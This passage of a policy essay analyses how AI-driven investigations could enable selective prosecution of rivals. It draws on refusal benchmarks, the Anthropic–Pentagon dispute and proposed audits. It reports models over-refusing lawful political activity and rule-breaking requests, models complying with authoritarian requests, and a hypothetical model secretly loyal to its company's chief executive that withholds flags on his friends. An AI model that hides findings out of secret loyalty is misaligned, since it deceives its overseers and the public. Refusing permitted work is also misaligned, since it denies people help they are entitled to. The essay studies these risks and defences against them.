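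Delegating also made the people giving instructions less honest. About 95 per cent were honest when they did the task themselves, compared with 12 to 16 per cent when they set a machine's priority on a scale from accuracy to profit. An official who asks software for "the most promising cases" could feel similarly removed from the result.

The stakes in these games were small, and the models are now old. The main objection to assuming that AI staff will obey is that newer models refuse some political requests. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of authoritarian governments. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 per cent. When the purpose of the requests was less obvious, all five models complied almost every time.

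*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The requests stated a goal but no method, so a model could not object to the means. On average, models refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user would gain power without anybody losing it, 14.5 per cent of those in which somebody else would lose power without the user gaining it, and 23.6 per cent of those in which the user would take power from somebody else. Models refused more often than average when requests were set in government or came from users who said they were AI agents. Refusing AI agents more often could hinder an enforcer whose AI staff give orders to other AI systems.

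These refusals would probably not stop an enforcer that removes its rivals one at a time. Models refused 41.3 per cent of attempts to take power from a whole society but only 13.8 per cent when the target was one person. An enforcer can also choose a model that refuses less often, since average refusal rates ranged from about 1 to 35 per cent across the 24 models. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, so the rates in actual use could be higher or lower.

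The enforcer may be able to target rivals without giving the model a suspicious request to refuse. The enforcer could ask for a list of every official whose savings far exceed their salary, as an honest anti-corruption office would, and a person could then pick out the rivals by hand.

Obedient AI investigators would not guarantee convictions, because judges, jurors and witnesses would still be human. This protects people less where an investigation itself deprives them of their liberty or property, as it often does in India.

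### Keeping others out

Forethought expects access to the most capable AI to become more exclusive. Rising costs could leave only a few developers able to build it, and senior people could restrict access on security grounds. For an investigator, exclusive access to records matters more than exclusive access to a model, because anyone with a suitable computer can run DeepSeek but very few people can search Fannie Mae's loan files. Governments can also keep the results to themselves, as China's discipline offices do with their flags.

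The best objection is that journalists and opponents will have AI too. Köbis, Starke and Rahwan distinguished in 2022 between top-down tools, which governments use, and bottom-up tools, which citizens and journalists use. Where a government publishes its tenders, land registers and officials' asset declarations, a small newsroom could now use AI to read all of them. It might find the comparable offenders a defendant needs to show that enforcement was selective, and it wouldn't need the enforcer's permission. That is a serious check on selective enforcement, and it gets stronger as models get cheaper.

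But outsiders can't force a bank to open its files, and they can't bring criminal charges. ProPublica could not see what Trump's cabinet members had told their lenders, and prosecutors often could not use what Brazil's Rosie found.

Commercial models may also be less helpful to citizens than to governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that models refused 34 per cent of requests for material such as flyers and poems criticising restrictive governments, compared with 14 per cent when the material criticised permissive governments. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, including rules that are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. The same team's newsletter piece, also titled *Blind Refusal* (Philosophy of Computing, 2026), contrasts this with Hall's finding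 that models tend to act on authoritarian orders.

These studies tested requests about protest and rule-breaking. A request to compare tenders with company records sounds more like accounting, so refusals might hardly affect investigative journalists. Martorell and colleagues also found that models were slightly more likely to refuse users who already had more power.

### The 1,000 officials after a complete search

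Now suppose the software is perfect. It investigates all 1,000 officials, finds all 400 offenders, 40 of whom are rivals, and gathers enough evidence to charge all 400.

| | 40 rivals investigated by hand | AI search, everyone charged | AI search, only rivals charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials investigated | 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rivals charged | about 16 | 40 | 40 |
| Others charged | 0 | 360 | 0 |
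| Hit rate | 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Files on uncharged offenders | 0 | 0 | 360 |

If the enforcer charges everyone, there is no selection. If one party sees the results and charges only its rivals, it removes all 40 of them and also has evidence against 360 other people. The enforcer now selects by choosing whom to charge rather than whom to search. In the first version of the example, it could honestly say that it knew of no offences by the other 360, but after a complete search it knows about every case it ignores.

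The enforcer can use the files much as Kuchma did in Ukraine, though only if officials know or suspect that it has them, and anyone it threatens becomes a witness to the threat. But AI could make group resistance harder if it also helped prosecutors bring more cases. In the example of 100 farm directors, if the prosecutor could bring 20 cases instead of ten, refusing to obey would never be the better choice, even if all 100 refused together.

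How much power the enforcer gains depends heavily on how many people the law makes guilty. If the enforcer fills the 40 empty posts with loyalists and frightens the other 360 offenders into obedience, it controls 400 of the 1,000 officials. The 600 who have committed no provable offence could still outvote those 400 if they trust that they are safe. If the law were so broad that 70 per cent of officials had broken it, the enforcer would have 70 posts to fill and evidence against another 630 officials, enough to control 700 of the 1,000.

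The 360 files also contain the evidence that defendants in cases like *Armstrong* could not get. They identify people who committed comparable offences and whom the enforcer knew about but chose not to charge. The enforcer would lose its leverage if it destroyed the files, but keeping them risks a court or a successor finding them.

### What it would cost to charge everyone

The hope is that cheap searches will let governments enforce the law against everyone. Even partial enforcement would help. An enforcer that could bring only 40 cases could use the complete list to charge the 40 worst offenders, or it could draw 40 names by lot, which would include about four rivals.

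But charging everyone would be very disruptive. In the example, the government would lose two-fifths of its officials at once. Many laws also cover far more people than anyone intends to punish. Charging every young man who, like David Wayte, had not registered for the draft would have required nearly ten times as many cases as federal prosecutors brought for all crimes in 2024.

Existing penalties may also be too harsh when every offender gets caught. If one offender in 50 pays a $5,000 fine, the average fine per offence is $100. If software catches all 50, the average rises to $5,000, although the law hasn't changed. A legislature that wanted to deter people as strongly as before could cut the fine to $100. A similar adjustment would be harder but more important for offences that carry prison terms or the loss of a career.

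Mistakes would also multiply. Software that wrongly flags a small share of innocent people does far more harm if it searches a whole country than if it searches a few hundred people. Everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong, would have to accept the government reading their records.

It would be better to narrow the law and reduce the penalties before enforcing it fully. Legislators could also grant an amnesty for minor past offences, which would remove much of the leverage in old files because those offences could no longer be prosecuted. But an enforcer that gains from a broad law can avoid the political backlash Jackson described in 1949 by continuing to charge only its rivals.

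### Companies as enforcers

AI companies also set and enforce rules on what customers may do with their models, and they can close accounts. A company could tolerate misuse by a friendly politician and cut off a critic for the same conduct. Records of what people asked a model could also give the company leverage over them. These are risks rather than documented practices, though Hall's tests included requests to search user data for a company's critics and target them.

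An AI company might also influence investigations that use its model. A model secretly loyal to the company's chief executive could avoid flagging his friends to police. This scenario combines Forethought's worry about secret loyalties with the omissions possible in China's systems. Hall points out that tests of a model's public version cannot show what the head of the company could make it do. Forethought recommends giving independent auditors access to models' internals and training data to look for secret loyalties.

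### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, refused to relax contract terms that barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first such designation of an American company. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had made two designations under different laws, according to an appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

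In late August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI, according to Fortune (2026). Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. But the government had also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing business with the company. Techdirt's *Pete Hegseth And His Department Of Unconstitutional Revenge Lose Again In California* (2026) quotes her finding that officials would not have acted without a "desire to make an example of Anthropic". She cancelled the designation of Anthropic and permanently blocked the measures.

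On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing military operation overseas. Katsas concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

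Both rulings can stand for now because the two designations rest on different laws, but they give conflicting accounts of the government's motive. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

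The designation raises the same problem of choosing targets as selective accountability, though it isn't strictly an example because refusing a contract term is not an offence. Every model that Martorell and colleagues tested refused some requests. If built-in refusals are enough to make a supplier a security risk, the government could probably exclude almost any AI company it chose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government can reply that it acted because of Anthropic's stance on the contract as well as Claude's refusals.

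The government has a serious argument about reliability. Soldiers need to know before an operation whether their software will work, and a supplier should not be able to decide that partway through. That is a good reason not to buy Claude, as Anthropic's own lawyer suggested, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), but a much weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military. Whichever court is right about the motive, other suppliers have now seen what can happen to a company that insists on limits.

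### Limits built into models

Forethought wants developers to train models to obey the law. That alone would do little against selective accountability, because each step can look lawful. An agency may search its own records, charge a guilty rival and decline to charge a guilty ally. Forethought also proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests, which addresses the problem more directly. But a model that processes one file at a time cannot detect that everyone charged belongs to the same party.

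A model with access to all the cases would be more useful. Forethought suggests that AI systems could alert independent bodies when somebody asks for help with a coup. An investigative system could also alert them when prosecutors charge nearly all the guilty rivals and almost none of the equally guilty allies. It would need data on officials' political ties, which an enforcer could misuse.

Built-in limits can also protect the wrong people. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China than a foreign or fictional place. They were also more cautious about organising people than about expressing opinions, even when the activity supported the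 government. The study could not establish whether Chinese regulation caused this pattern, but the results suggest that a model's limits may follow the interests of the government that regulates its developer.

Forethought argued in April 2025 that terms of service for AI would be hard to remove because a government cannot unilaterally change them for AI it buys. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could exclude the company for insisting on them, and the D.C. Circuit has allowed this. A government could also choose a more permissive model.

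### Shared access, logs and dropped flags

Forethought recommends giving several parties access to powerful AI, including legislators from all major parties. If opposition legislators could run the same searches as the enforcer, they could find the 360 offenders it had spared. But they could also use the files as leverage themselves, or agree with the enforcer that neither side would expose the other. It would be safer to show them only each flag's date, the type of offence, the official's party and the outcome, and let a judge decide when to reveal a name.

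Forethought also wants AI developers to log how people use their systems and review the logs for misuse. An outside body should keep an AI investigator's log, since the enforcer could alter its own copy. Such a log would have shown who first asked for Letitia James's mortgage file. For a system that searches everyone, the log would be less informative because it would record 1,000 identical searches, so it would also have to record who opened each result and what they did next.

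Reviewing the flags an enforcer ignored is the most direct test of whether it spared its allies. With the imperfect software, the enforcer charged 32 rivals and ignored 315 flags on other officials, 288 of which were correct. If a reviewer properly investigated 20 of those 315, chosen at random, about 18 would turn out to be provable offences. The enforcer would then have to explain why it had checked every flag on a rival and none of these. This review takes far less work than a lottery audit, because the software has already found the likely offenders.

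An enforcer could defeat the review by choosing databases and thresholds that keep its allies from being flagged, so the reviewers would also need to inspect the settings and run their own searches. They would need a budget the enforcer can't cut, which the US housing regulator's inspector general lacked. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that they become harder to remove once other powerful people rely on them.

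The European Union has written some of these ideas into law. Its AI Act classifies several police uses of AI as high-risk, including profiling people during criminal investigations. These systems must keep automatic logs and allow human oversight, and public authorities must assess the effects on people's rights before using them. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027.

The duties would make an investigation easier to reconstruct, but the agency using the system generally keeps the logs itself, and the Act does not require anyone to compare the flags the agency dropped with the cases it pursued. The Act's preamble also says that AI for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement. A government that selected its targets through tax audits might therefore avoid these duties.
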